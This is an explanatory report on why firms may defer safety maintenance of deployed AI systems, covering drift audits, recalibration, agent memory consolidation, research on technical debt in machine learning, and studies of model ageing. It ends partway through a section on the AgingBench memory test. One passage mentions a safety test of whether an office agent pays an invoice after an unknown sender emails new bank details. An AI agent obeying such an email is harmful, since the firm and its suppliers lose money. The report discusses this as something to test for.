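# Economic incentives to defer maintenance and consolidation work in deployed AI systems

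## What maintenance does a deployed AI system need?

Organisations that deploy an AI system have to maintain it after release. They check whether its answers are still right, correct its probability estimates, repeat the safety tests it passed before launch, clean up what it has stored and remove unused code. Most of these jobs are familiar from ordinary software, where engineers call the extra work created by postponing them technical debt. With AI systems, much of the work costs money now to prevent harm, and prevented harm does not appear in invoices or sales figures. Whether firms will do enough of this work therefore depends partly on their economic incentives.

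The developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use, may share the maintenance work. They can be the same organisation, as when a bank trains a fraud detector for its own accounts, or separate ones, such as a software company and a hospital that has never seen the company's training data.

An AI system needs maintenance after release even if it was tested beforehand. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. They point out that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A modern AI system may also respond differently to the same input. The setting in which a system is used changes too, as two invented but ordinary cases show.

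### A hospital model over one year

Suppose a hospital buys a model that uses age, blood tests and vital signs to estimate a ward patient's chance of deteriorating within a day. A nurse from the emergency team visits every patient whose estimate reaches 25 per cent. In January the model works as promised.

Even if nobody changes a deployed model, it can be affected by drift, which is a change in the data a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, since its developer built it. Suppose a clinic closes and its elderly patients start coming to a nearby hospital that uses an AI model. This change in the model's inputs is data drift. If the hospital then begins to treat milder cases at home, the patients who remain on the ward are sicker than their recorded readings suggest. This change in what the same readings mean for a patient is concept drift. *Scalable Agile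 Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives new treatments that alter outcome rates as another example. Drift can be abrupt. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a shift in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic forced the shutdown of a widely used sepsis alert system.

A drift audit is a scheduled check of whether drift has made a system less accurate, fair or safe. Part of the audit measures how much the inputs have changed, often with the population stability index. For a hospital system, auditors can sort patients into groups, multiply each group's change in share by the logarithm of its new share divided by its old one, and add up the results. If patients over 85 go from 10 to 25 per cent of admissions, the index for that two-way split is about 0.16. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026),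 in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, count values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything above as high.

The rest of the audit depends on patient outcomes, which become available late. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that missing inputs and delayed data gave earlier warning of declining performance than outcome records did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how staff worked and recorded information than with changes in the patients. Calibration often worsened before the models' ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients did.

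Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 300 patients a 20 per cent risk of deteriorating, about 60 of them will deteriorate. Suppose that, after June, the number rises to 100 in every 300. Their real risk is now one in three, well above the level at which the nurse should come, but the screen still shows 20 per cent, so nobody comes. The model may still rank patients as well as before, with the sickest at the top, and a hospital that checks only the ranking will find nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues found roughly this when they tested a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data on six later years of emergency visits in Western Australia. The ranking held up on average, but the calibration got worse. Ranking is enough for deciding whom to see first, but *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department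 Admission Prediction Model* points out that a manager who adds up probabilities to forecast tonight's demand for beds needs calibration.

Recalibration restores the agreement. In the example, odds of 1 to 4 have become 1 to 2, so if the shift is the same for everybody, the hospital can double every patient's odds. A patient who used to score 50 per cent now scores 67 per cent. Statisticians call this an update of the intercept. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends first updating the intercept and the slope, which widens or narrows the gaps between scores, then moving to partial or full retraining if those repairs fail. Updating the intercept takes little work once someone has collected the recent outcomes, but collecting them is a large part of the job.

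An old clinical model's extra errors can affect many patients over years of admissions, even if they may seem few on any one ward. In a scenario of 100 intensive-care patients, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found that a sepsis model about a decade old missed one more of the 11 true cases and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

When the developer ships a new version in September, someone has to repeat the tests the hospital ran on the old one in January. They need to check whether the new version still catches sepsis in patients on dialysis and what it does when a laboratory value is missing. Participants in the NIST workshops named rapid vendor releases as a separate difficulty. In November the hospital scraps a blood analyser but leaves behind the few lines of code that converted its units. The code does nothing until a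 new device writes to the same field, and then it converts readings that were already correct.

### An office agent and its memory

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. Suppose a company has an agent handle its supplier orders and lets it keep notes between sessions. By December, the notes include three copies of the finance director's preference for PDF invoices. They also give two different limits for orders without approval, €5,000 in a note from February and €2,000 in one from August, and include a detailed record of a login procedure that failed.

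*Dreams*, a documentation page from Claude developer Anthropic, describes how an agent's memory accumulates duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) calls this accumulation memory debt. In its experiments, agents that stored everything repeated approaches that had already failed, because the record of the failure looked relevant to the new task.

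Consolidation means reorganising an agent's stored memory by merging, correcting, summarising and deleting entries. Memory pruning is the part that deletes stale, duplicate or harmful entries. In a simple example from Du's *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), three separate records of a user correcting a date become one entry about the user's preferred date format. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) uses "consolidation" more narrowly to mean merging, and treats updating and forgetting as separate operations, but warns that a system without any of these operations gradually becomes a store of noise.

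*SLICE-Mem* (2026) describes a cautious method in which rules handle the obvious cases first. A language model then compares each entry with similar earlier ones and chooses one of four actions: leave both alone, mark the later one as a duplicate, mark the older one as outdated and link it to its replacement, or note that the two are related and both still hold. The model would mark the February spending limit as outdated and link it to the August one. The method doesn't delete any entries, so a wrong decision can be reversed.

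Customers can now buy this work as a service. Anthropic announced its version in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A background job reads the agent's notes and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new set of notes without changing the old one. The job takes from minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges for the amount of text processed, so the price rises roughly in line with the number and length of the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the customer can let the changes take effect automatically or have people review them first. Review adds the cost of staff time.

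There are good reasons to pay for the review. Du describes how an instruction such as "never touch the production database" can survive one round of summarising but be lost by the third because it came up only once. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and had the model rewrite its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds it solved only about half of them. When it wrote its notes on all the puzzles in a single pass, it still solved all 19. Chauhan and colleagues, who favour pruning, report one long conversation in which their method deleted 43 per cent of the store and the agent performed much worse than one that had kept everything. More consolidation is not always better, so a firm may sometimes be right to run it less often.

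The company should also repeat the office agent's safety tests whenever it changes the underlying model, and arguably after a large consolidation of the agent's notes, since they affect what the agent does. For example, it might test whether the agent refuses to pay an invoice after an unknown sender emails new bank details.

### Technical debt

The standard way of thinking about postponed maintenance comes from a short report on investment software, *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, in which Ward Cunningham (1992) wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. If they do not, every minute they spend on the not-quite-right version counts as interest. Cunningham called this danger "the failure to consolidate".

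Technical debt is future work that someone creates by taking a shortcut now. The principal is the work of fixing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work the shortcut causes until someone fixes it. For example, a shopkeeper might throw receipts into a box instead of filing them. Sorting the box would take five hours, which is the principal. Until then, each search takes twenty minutes instead of five, and the extra fifteen minutes are the interest. After twenty searches, the shopkeeper has lost five hours and still has to sort the box.

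Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, makes a similar calculation for software. If tidying a program takes five days and saves two on each new feature, it saves time overall from the third feature on. Fowler also notes that, unlike interest on a bank loan, the extra work caused by messy code arises only when somebody has to work on that code, so a messy program that nobody needs to change can stay messy.

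Neglected safety maintenance is more like the bank loan, because the harm accumulates even if no engineer ever opens the file. The hospital's badly calibrated model adds to the harm as it scores patients, and much of that harm falls on patients who need a nurse's visit but don't get one.

### Revenue and safety

Some maintenance visibly protects a company's income. If an advertising company uses a model to predict which advertisements visitors will click, and the predictions get worse as tastes change, clicks and income fall, which gives the company a strong reason to retrain the model. When the hospital model starts giving too few warnings, there may be no similar financial loss. The hospital loses no income that week, and the developer still receives its licence fee. Safety maintenance is recurring work after release whose main benefit is fewer or milder harms, rather than new features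 or revenue.

Many maintenance tasks serve both commercial and safety purposes. Recalibrating a forecast of admissions helps a hospital staff its beds and spares patients a night on a trolley. In the experiments of Chauhan and colleagues, agents generally did better at their tasks when they stored about 30 per cent less, an improvement customers would pay for, and the same clean-up might also remove an outdated spending limit or somebody's medical details. Deleting unused code mainly makes the next change cheaper, but it also improves safety somewhat. Repeating safety tests, or checking whether errors fall more heavily on one group of patients, is nearly pure safety work. A firm can retrain a model every night without having repeated its safety tests since launch, so any assessment of evidence that firms maintain their AI systems has to consider which kind of maintenance the evidence covers.

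### Why the work can wait

A deployed system usually keeps running when its owner skips maintenance. Cunningham observed that immature code may satisfy the customer completely. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because a model will return a number for almost any patient, including kinds of patient absent from its training data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that such systems "tend to fail silently".

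Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, distinguish loud failures, which set off alarms, from silent ones, which pass every standard health check. In one silent failure, two processes handling the same conversation each saved a copy of its history, and the later copy erased what the earlier one had added. The system reported success on every request. Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because they were running a separate test of conversation consistency. They work for a company in this line of business and their catalogue has just five entries, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce.

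*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines a larger collection of 36 publicly documented AI incidents and classes 19 as silent. The median time to detection was two hours for the four infrastructure failures, none of them silent, and thirty days for the five evaluation failures, all of them silent. The groups are tiny, and the collection favours incidents with documented harm, so the proportions may not hold for AI systems in general. Still, a manager with a tight budget can't easily tell whether a month without complaints was free of problems.

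### Deferral and skimping

Deferral means putting maintenance off past its due or planned date. This can be sensible. A hospital that will replace its model in eight weeks has little reason to recalibrate it now, and *Managing Technical Debt* says the reasons for taking on technical debt are "not all bad". Skimping means deferring maintenance beyond the point that minimises total cost to everyone affected, including the firm.

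Suppose the hospital saves €10,000 by skipping the autumn audit. If the additional errors before the next audit would cost patients and the hospital €4,000 in total, waiting is the right choice. If they would cost €30,000, of which only €3,000 falls on the hospital, waiting still saves the hospital money, but it is skimping because the total cost exceeds the saving.

An overdue audit therefore shows only that the firm deferred the work. To show that the firm skimped, one also needs to know how much harm the delay caused, including harm to people outside the firm. Silent failures make the harm to outsiders hard to measure. The question is whether the economics of technical debt gives good reason to expect firms to skimp on safety maintenance, and whether what firms do, spend and report supports that expectation.

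## What has research on technical debt in machine learning found?

In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied Cunningham's idea of technical debt, which he had used for ordinary software, to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, they wrote that, in their experience, such systems were fairly quick and cheap to build and launch but difficult and expensive to maintain as they grew older. The paper explains why with examples but gives no figures for the cost. Later researchers have tried to measure the debt, mostly by searching code for signs of it.

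### Why upkeep costs more than building

Engineers divide ordinary software into parts with clear boundaries so that they can change one part without disturbing the rest. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning erodes these boundaries because a trained model mixes all its inputs together. They call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the hospital described earlier adds a frailty score to its model. After retraining, the model gives less weight to age and different weights to the blood tests, so its predictions change even for young patients who aren't frail, and engineers have to retest the whole model.

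Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for software that depends on a model without the model's owners knowing. If the hospital's staffing office copies the risk scores into a spreadsheet that sets the number of night nurses, a recalibration that doubles every patient's odds will also change the number of nurses. The people who recalibrated the model may never have heard of the spreadsheet. After causing a problem they couldn't foresee, they have a reason not to change the model next time.

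A model can also influence its own future training data, which is called a direct feedback loop. When the hospital's model gives a high score, a nurse visits, and some of those patients recover because of the visit. The next round of training data contains high-scoring patients who did well, so the retrained model may rate similar patients as safer than they are. Loops can also run between separate systems. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving either system changes what visitors click, and therefore the data the other learns from.

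Dependence on data is harder to trace than dependence on code, because programmers have good tools for finding out which pieces of code use which. In one example from the paper, a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers in its model to ease the transition. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The model still relies on them for some products, so its predictions suddenly get worse. A model can also get worse when another team corrects a small, long-standing error in the data it uses, because the model has adjusted to the error.

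Code left over from abandoned experiments is another source of debt. Engineers often test an idea by adding a switch to the live program, which takes little work. But ten forgotten on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations of settings, far more than anyone will test. Sculley and colleagues point to the trading firm Knight Capital, whose sudden losses apparently came from obsolete code of this kind.

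Like Cunningham, "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" accepts that some debt is worth taking on, but it notes that the metaphor provides no strict measure of how much debt a system has. A team's speed doesn't show that its debt is low, because the team may be working fast by taking shortcuts.

### An early score

Breck, Cai and colleagues, also at Google, proposed *The ML Test Score* in 2017, partly because it is hard to decide how much time to spend reducing a debt that nobody can measure. The score is based on 28 tests, seven each for the data, the model, the supporting infrastructure and the monitoring of the live system. A team earns half a point for each test it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for each one that runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four subtotals. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for the model, 6 for infrastructure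 and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1, which Breck and colleagues say may indicate serious holes in reliability.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about how they test machine learning systems. For most of the tests, at least half of the teams had done something, but no test was in place at more than 80 per cent of the teams. One of the rarest was a check that a system prepares its inputs the same way in training and in live use. For example, training code might replace a missing blood result with the ward average while the live code replaces it with zero. Breck and colleagues describe this mismatch as a cause of problems for a wide range of teams, and suggest that few check for it partly because the check is difficult.

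Convenience also affected whether teams ran other tests. Many teams tried new models on a small share of users first, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software did it once and found it so painful that it said it would never do it again. Several teams did no monitoring of their own because they expected a larger team, which supplied their data or used their results, to notice any problem.

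The interviews are almost a decade old and come from a single company with a strong testing culture. The score also counts precautions but doesn't measure the lost hours, expense or harm caused by omitting one, so a team could raise its score considerably without fixing its most dangerous gap.

### Shortcuts that programmers admit

Programmers often leave notes such as "TODO: fix this properly" in their code. Researchers call these notes self-admitted technical debt and have built software that finds them in thousands of projects.

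*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 open-source machine-learning projects with 318 other projects, using code written up to the summer of 2021. Programmers admitted a shortcut in 1.87 per cent of comments in the machine-learning projects and 0.93 per cent in the others. The shortcuts also appeared sooner in the machine-learning projects, after a median of 10 days compared with 1,405 days in the others.

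The machine-learning programmers also seemed to remove their technical debt faster, with a median of 1.1 years against 4.1 for other programmers. But in the same analysis, a shortcut in a machine-learning project had an 89 per cent chance of still being there after two years. Both results can be right only if the medians leave out the shortcuts that nobody removed. Machine-learning programmers seem to have left most shortcuts in place and removed the rest sooner than other programmers did.

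In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) compared 159 software projects built on language models, all begun since November 2022, with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 projects without machine learning.

| Findings of Selvanayagam and colleagues | Language-model projects | Older machine-learning projects | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
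| Comments that admit a shortcut | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time to a project's first admitted shortcut | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time a shortcut lasts | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Shortcuts removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First shortcuts in a file removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Machine-learning projects had about 1.3 times as many admitted shortcuts as other software, down from twice as many in the older study. Programmers in all three groups removed about half of their shortcuts, but almost never the first one in a file. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that early shortcuts last because later code builds on them, which makes them too much work to revisit, while programmers clear up recent and local ones during routine work.

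These percentages are rough. When the researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from language-model projects, they found that 44 per cent contained no admission of debt. If that error rate holds throughout, the true figure for those projects is about 2.2 per cent instead of 3.95. The researchers did not check the other two groups in the same way, so the small differences between groups could come from the software that flagged the comments. The language-model projects are also younger, so programmers have had less time to remove shortcuts. Programmers can also delete a comment without fixing the problem, or fix the problem and leave the comment.

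Many of the notes in which programmers admit to shortcuts concern their own convenience or costs. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) found 6,042 admitted shortcuts in 93,142 files of code that use language models from companies such as OpenAI. They read 998 of the shortcuts, and fewer than one in five concerned anything specific to language models. Of those that did, 66 were about prompts, the written instructions a program sends to a model, and 21 were about the cost of running the model. One programmer had made a note to switch to a model at a tenth of the price.

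Some shortcuts remain because the programmer can't yet remove them. Selvanayagam and colleagues found code that programmers couldn't change until another organisation updated its software, and workarounds that stood in for tools a model's developer had not released. A firm can have a lot of old debt of this kind without having neglected any maintenance.

After more than a decade of such work, researchers are still settling basic terms. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies for what they say about algorithm debt, which arises when programmers knowingly use an inefficient method to save time, and the system later runs slowly, copes badly with growth or loses accuracy. Much of the literature discusses algorithm debt only implicitly, or under other names such as model debt and data debt. An earlier study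 had found that it made up between 5.6 and 20.7 per cent of the debt that developers had admitted to in popular deep-learning frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build neural networks. The survey lists nine warning signs of algorithm debt and calls for ways to measure, detect and reduce it.

### Debt and tax in AI agents

There is even less evidence on AI agents. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (June 2026), a study plan published before its results, noted that nobody had yet studied admitted debt in agent software. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (August 2026) then reviewed the causes and forms of such debt.

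In a theoretical paper, *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) distinguish two burdens on a firm that has an AI agent. Agentic technical debt is the backlog of problems the firm has created through expedient choices about the agent's design and governance. Stochastic tax is the recurring cost of keeping an agent within acceptable limits when its behaviour varies by chance from one run to the next. The office agent's two contradictory spending limits are debt, which someone can clear by correcting the notes. Checking a sample of the agent's payments every month is part of the tax, and the firm has to keep doing it even if the notes are correct.

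The firm scores its debt from 0 to 1 in six areas: prompts and context, tools, memory, the order in which the agent performs its steps, monitoring and governance, and dependence on a particular supplier. It combines the scores into an overall figure, D. In each area, debt grows with the product of three factors: the pressure to make changes, the share of changes that staff make as quick patches, and the weakness of the firm's controls. A firm under heavy pressure therefore adds no debt this way if it makes no quick patches. Changes by an outside supplier also add debt, in proportion to the firm's exposure to them, while repairs reduce debt.

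The tax has eight categories, including monitoring, repeated attempts, human review and retesting after a change. The monthly cost of each category is

cost = (F + V × N) × (1 + β × D) × Ψ

F is the fixed monthly cost, V is the cost per transaction, and N is the number of transactions. β (beta) sets how strongly debt raises the cost. Ψ (psi) adjusts for how widely people use the agent, how many tools it has, how long its tasks are, how freely it can act, and how much the underlying model varies. Ψ equals 1 under the reference conditions.

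An agent might process 1,000 invoices a month under those conditions. For retesting, Hydari and colleagues set F at $400, V at $0.002 and β at 1.8, so retesting costs $402 a month without any debt. A debt score of 0.1 raises that to $402 × 1.18, or about $474, and a score of 0.6 raises it to $402 × 2.08, or about $836.

Their simulation adds up all eight categories:

| Invoices a month | Tax per invoice, low debt (D = 0.1) | Tax per invoice, high debt (D = 0.6) |
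|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.81 | $2.63 |
| 10,000 | $0.75 | $1.08 |

The tax per invoice falls as the firm processes more invoices, because it spreads its fixed costs over a larger number, but debt takes away part of the saving. At the larger scale, a firm with no debt still pays $0.69 per invoice. In a second simulation, two firms start with a debt score of 0.1. One lets its debt grow by 0.04 a month, and the other reduces it at the same rate until none is left. After a year, the first pays $1.07 per invoice and the second $0.69, a difference of about $45,600 a year at that volume.

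Hydari and colleagues say they chose these parameters for illustration, and they did not measure them at any firm. Debt raises costs in the simulation because they set β above zero. The comparison between the two firms also leaves out what the second firm spends on repairs, so it can't show that the repairs are worth what they cost.

The model is also a flawed guide to safety maintenance. It counts monitoring and retesting as part of the tax, so a firm that stopped doing either would lower its tax. If the agent pays the wrong account, the model counts the supplier's loss only where the firm itself has to put things right. Hydari and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They note that average costs represent rare but severe failures badly, and recommend tracking the risk of such failures separately. They also accept that a high tax may be prudent in safety-critical work.

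### How far the comparison with a loan holds

Unlike a bank loan, technical debt has an uncertain interest rate and no fixed payment dates. The company that left old product numbers in its model paid nothing for a year and then paid a great deal at once. Suppose one shortcut costs a firm €100 every month, and another carries a 1 per cent chance each month of a €10,000 failure. The average cost is the same, but the second shortcut has about an 89 per cent chance of costing nothing in its first year, and a manager could easily conclude from this that the firm had no debt.

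Unlike financial debt, technical debt has no lender to demand repayment. The person who takes the shortcut may have moved to another job by the time it causes trouble, and colleagues or people outside the firm may bear the consequences. Breck and colleagues describe a model that one engineer retrains by hand once or twice a year. If that engineer leaves, the rest of the team may find it hard to repeat the process, even with careful written instructions.

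If a hospital replaces its model, it never has to tidy the old model's code. The remaining principal of that technical debt disappears, unlike a car loan, which the borrower still owes after scrapping the car. Replacing the model does not help patients whom the old one has already harmed.

The debt metaphor fits drift worst. Cunningham's debt begins with a shortcut, whereas a hospital whose patients change has to do extra work even if its engineers built the model perfectly. "Tax" is a better word for regular drift audits and repeated safety tests, because the work keeps recurring. Skipping an audit that is due does resemble borrowing, because the hospital saves money now and may spend more later, but unlike a borrower, it may end up owing nothing.

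### What the research measures and what it leaves out

Most of this research examines how debt harms the people who build and own the software. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes (2025) asked nine machine-learning professionals which problems in code lead to debt, and named rework, productivity, quality and team morale as the stakes. Bhatia and colleagues mention wrong predictions, but the consequences they list are for the vendor's reputation, its finances and its users' experience.

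Counting the shortcuts that developers admit in code comments can make safety work look unimportant. Of the admitted shortcuts that Selvanayagam and colleagues sorted by stage of development, 30 per cent concerned deployment and monitoring, 8 per cent evaluation and 4 per cent alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. They conclude that teams can move faster on evaluation and alignment with minimal technical risk. That may be sensible advice about which code to tidy first, but the count covers only code that somebody has written, so it misses work that was never done, such as a drift audit that nobody scheduled. A project may have few admitted shortcuts in its safety tests because it has few safety tests.

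A few works consider people outside the development team. Simon and colleagues mention "ethics debt", a type earlier researchers had proposed. *The ML Test Score* includes a test for whether a model works fairly for different groups. When Breck and colleagues raised this with a team working on speech, the team was confident its system couldn't be biased because it dealt only with sound waves. The interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the team agreed it had not considered the question. None of these works estimates how much harm such gaps cause.

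Some papers suggest why people take shortcuts, leave them in place or remove them. Sculley and colleagues blame deadlines for shortcuts, and urge teams to reward deleting unneeded inputs as much as improving accuracy. Selvanayagam and colleagues expected the race to release language-model products to encourage shortcuts, but found no more of them than in older machine-learning projects. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) found that programmers removed admitted debt from seven deep-learning frameworks sooner than earlier studies had found for traditional software. It suggested that having many users puts pressure on programmers to do so, but did not test that explanation.

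These accounts describe how programmers and teams behave. None of them predicts how long a firm will postpone maintenance or whether it will skimp on it. Hydari and colleagues come closest to modeling a firm, but their model takes the amount of repair and the share of shortcuts as inputs. To predict a firm's behavior, a model would have to derive those numbers from what the firm saves by waiting, how fast its losses grow in the meantime, and how much of those losses it bears.

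## What happens when maintenance is skipped, and how fast?

A firm saves money by postponing maintenance, but the system may get worse in the meantime. To measure how fast predictive models get worse, researchers freeze a model and test it on data from later years. With AI agents, they let the agent's memory fill up over many sessions and keep asking about things the user mentioned early on. The results range from systems that hardly change in eight years to systems that lose most of what they had stored after a single update.

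### Early evidence on ageing models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran a broad early test of what they called "AI aging". They used 32 datasets on the weather, waits for hospital examinations, flight delays and share prices, and tried four standard types of model on each. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date and tested it again some time later. They divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training. A ratio of 2 means the typical error has grown by about 41 per cent.

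The models got worse with age in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure doesn't measure how far they declined, and the individual patterns are more informative. Some errors rose gradually, while others stayed almost level for several years. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then broke down, while a simple regression trained on the same data remained accurate. Sometimes the median error hardly changed, but the gap between the better and worse predictions widened. In other cases, the error rose and fell with the seasons, so a model could appear to recover without any repair.

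Vela and colleagues deliberately left out datasets with abrupt changes, so someone auditing only the data could have missed these breakdowns. They concluded that data drift alone isn't enough to explain why a model fails or to decide when to retrain it.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Later studies have followed medical models for up to nine years. Several found the same pattern as in the invented hospital, where the model still ranked patients well but its probabilities became inaccurate. Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To check calibration, they can divide the number of cases that occurred by the number the model predicted. A result of 1 means the predictions were right on average.

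The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new treatment halves every patient's odds of the outcome, the order doesn't change and the AUC stays about the same, but the model's probabilities are now too high.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, which engineers can correct by updating the model's intercept, from structural drift, in which the inputs become better or worse predictors of the outcome and engineers have to re-estimate the model. In a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between eras. Even so, a model fitted to the older data showed only level drift, because some of the changes cancelled each other out. An auditor who only counted the changed associations would have overestimated how much the model had deteriorated.

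A model's predicted probabilities can develop large errors even when its ability to rank people by risk barely changes. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss, built on a 2016 US health survey, by applying it unchanged to later rounds. By 2024 its AUC, a measure of ranking, had fallen from 0.864 to 0.850, a difference few users would notice. But only 79 cases occurred for every 100 the model predicted, compared with 101 in 2016. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an earlier study in which seven models for acute kidney injury also kept ranking patients well over nine years while their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

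A model can be poorly calibrated on new patients even when they closely resemble the original ones. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a finished model on 152 later patients, who did not differ significantly from the original group in any model input or in their rate of thirst. The AUC was still 0.88, but the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. Drift may not be the cause, since the sample was small and the interval short. The model may have been overconfident from the start, which is a common result of overfitting.

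### A risk score for five million veterans

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million patients to estimate each veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Several offices use the score to identify the 10% of patients at highest risk. The researchers applied the version trained on 2016 data to each year's patients up to 2020, nearly 28 million observations in all.

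The score's performance did not change significantly in the first two years, but then its list of high-risk patients became less reliable. Of the veterans it placed in the top tenth for risk in 2016, 18.3 per cent went into hospital or died within 90 days. In 2020 the figure was 14.3 per cent, which meant about 18,300 more false alarms.

Kolla and colleagues connect the decline with the COVID-19 pandemic, but the pandemic can hardly explain all of it. In their yearly figures, about two-thirds of the fall came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. They measured the outcomes for the December 2019 scores in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning in the United States.

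The decline also came partly from a drop in the share of veterans who were hospitalised or died within 90 days, from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent over the same years. When fewer people fall ill, a list of fixed length contains more false alarms, even if the model ranks people as well as before. In both 2016 and 2020, the tenth of veterans ranked at highest risk included about 48 per cent of those who had a bad outcome, so the ranking seems to have held up.

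The probabilities behind the scores had also become inaccurate for the patients at highest risk. But recalibrating them would not have improved the list, because recalibration keeps patients in the same order and so selects the same people. An office that uses only the ranking therefore loses nothing by skipping recalibration.

### Models that barely changed

Some models need little attention for years. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a score built on 2015 answers against four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. The ratio of observed to predicted cases was 0.83 in 2017, 0.92 in 2019, 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023.

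The score's predictions were therefore furthest off after two years and almost exactly right after six. If its owner had lowered every prediction to match the 2017 survey and then left the score alone, it would have underestimated the number of cases in 2021 by about a fifth. Errors that fluctuate like this don't build up like interest on a debt, and a single correction at the wrong time can make later predictions worse.

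*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reports that a model predicting death after surgery also kept most of its performance in live hospital use, with a statistically significant but modest fall in AUC. The original model covered both inpatients and outpatients, but the new test covered only inpatients, so even that small fall may have little to do with the model's age.

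Outside medicine, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) examined models that learn from many time series at once, such as the sales of many products. Retraining them less often did not reduce stability, the degree to which successive forecasts for the same period agree. For some series, never retraining gave the most stable forecasts.

A model whose accuracy declines slowly isn't necessarily accurate. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared several ways of training models to predict suicide risk, measuring how much AUC each had lost relative to a newly trained model of the same kind. After eight years, two of the methods had lost more than 17 per cent. The method that lost least, about 5 per cent, was also the least accurate when new. The paper's own method was more accurate than that one to begin with, and lost about 2.6 per cent in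 two years and 7.7 per cent in eight.

None of these studies used a random sample of deployed models, so they can't show whether most models stay stable. They do show that a firm can't assume a fixed rate of decline and has to measure how its own model declines.

### How AgingBench tests an agent's memory

Changes in an agent's memory can make it perform worse even if its language model stays the same. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called AgingBench to measure this decline. They distinguish four mechanisms, which the office agent with its supplier orders can illustrate.

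| Mechanism | Example | How AgingBench measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A summary leaves out a supplier's account number | Share of facts missing from the memory at the end |
| Interference | The agent finds another supplier's number instead | Fall in accuracy on facts still in the memory |
| Revision | The agent applies February's spending limit after August's change | Share of changed values for which the agent gives a different version |
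| Maintenance | A new model takes over the notes and drops some of them | Extra share of stored facts lost, compared with a run without the new model |

In this scheme, "maintenance" means damage that an upkeep event causes, not damage from neglect.

Each test simulates a user who talks to an assistant over 50 or 200 dated sessions. A program plants facts in ordinary conversation and later adds similar ones to compete with them. In one run, the user mentions a library membership number, 46912, and later sessions bring up the numbers of an uncle and a cousin. After every session, the memory system updates what it has stored:

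new memory = U(old memory, session; θ)

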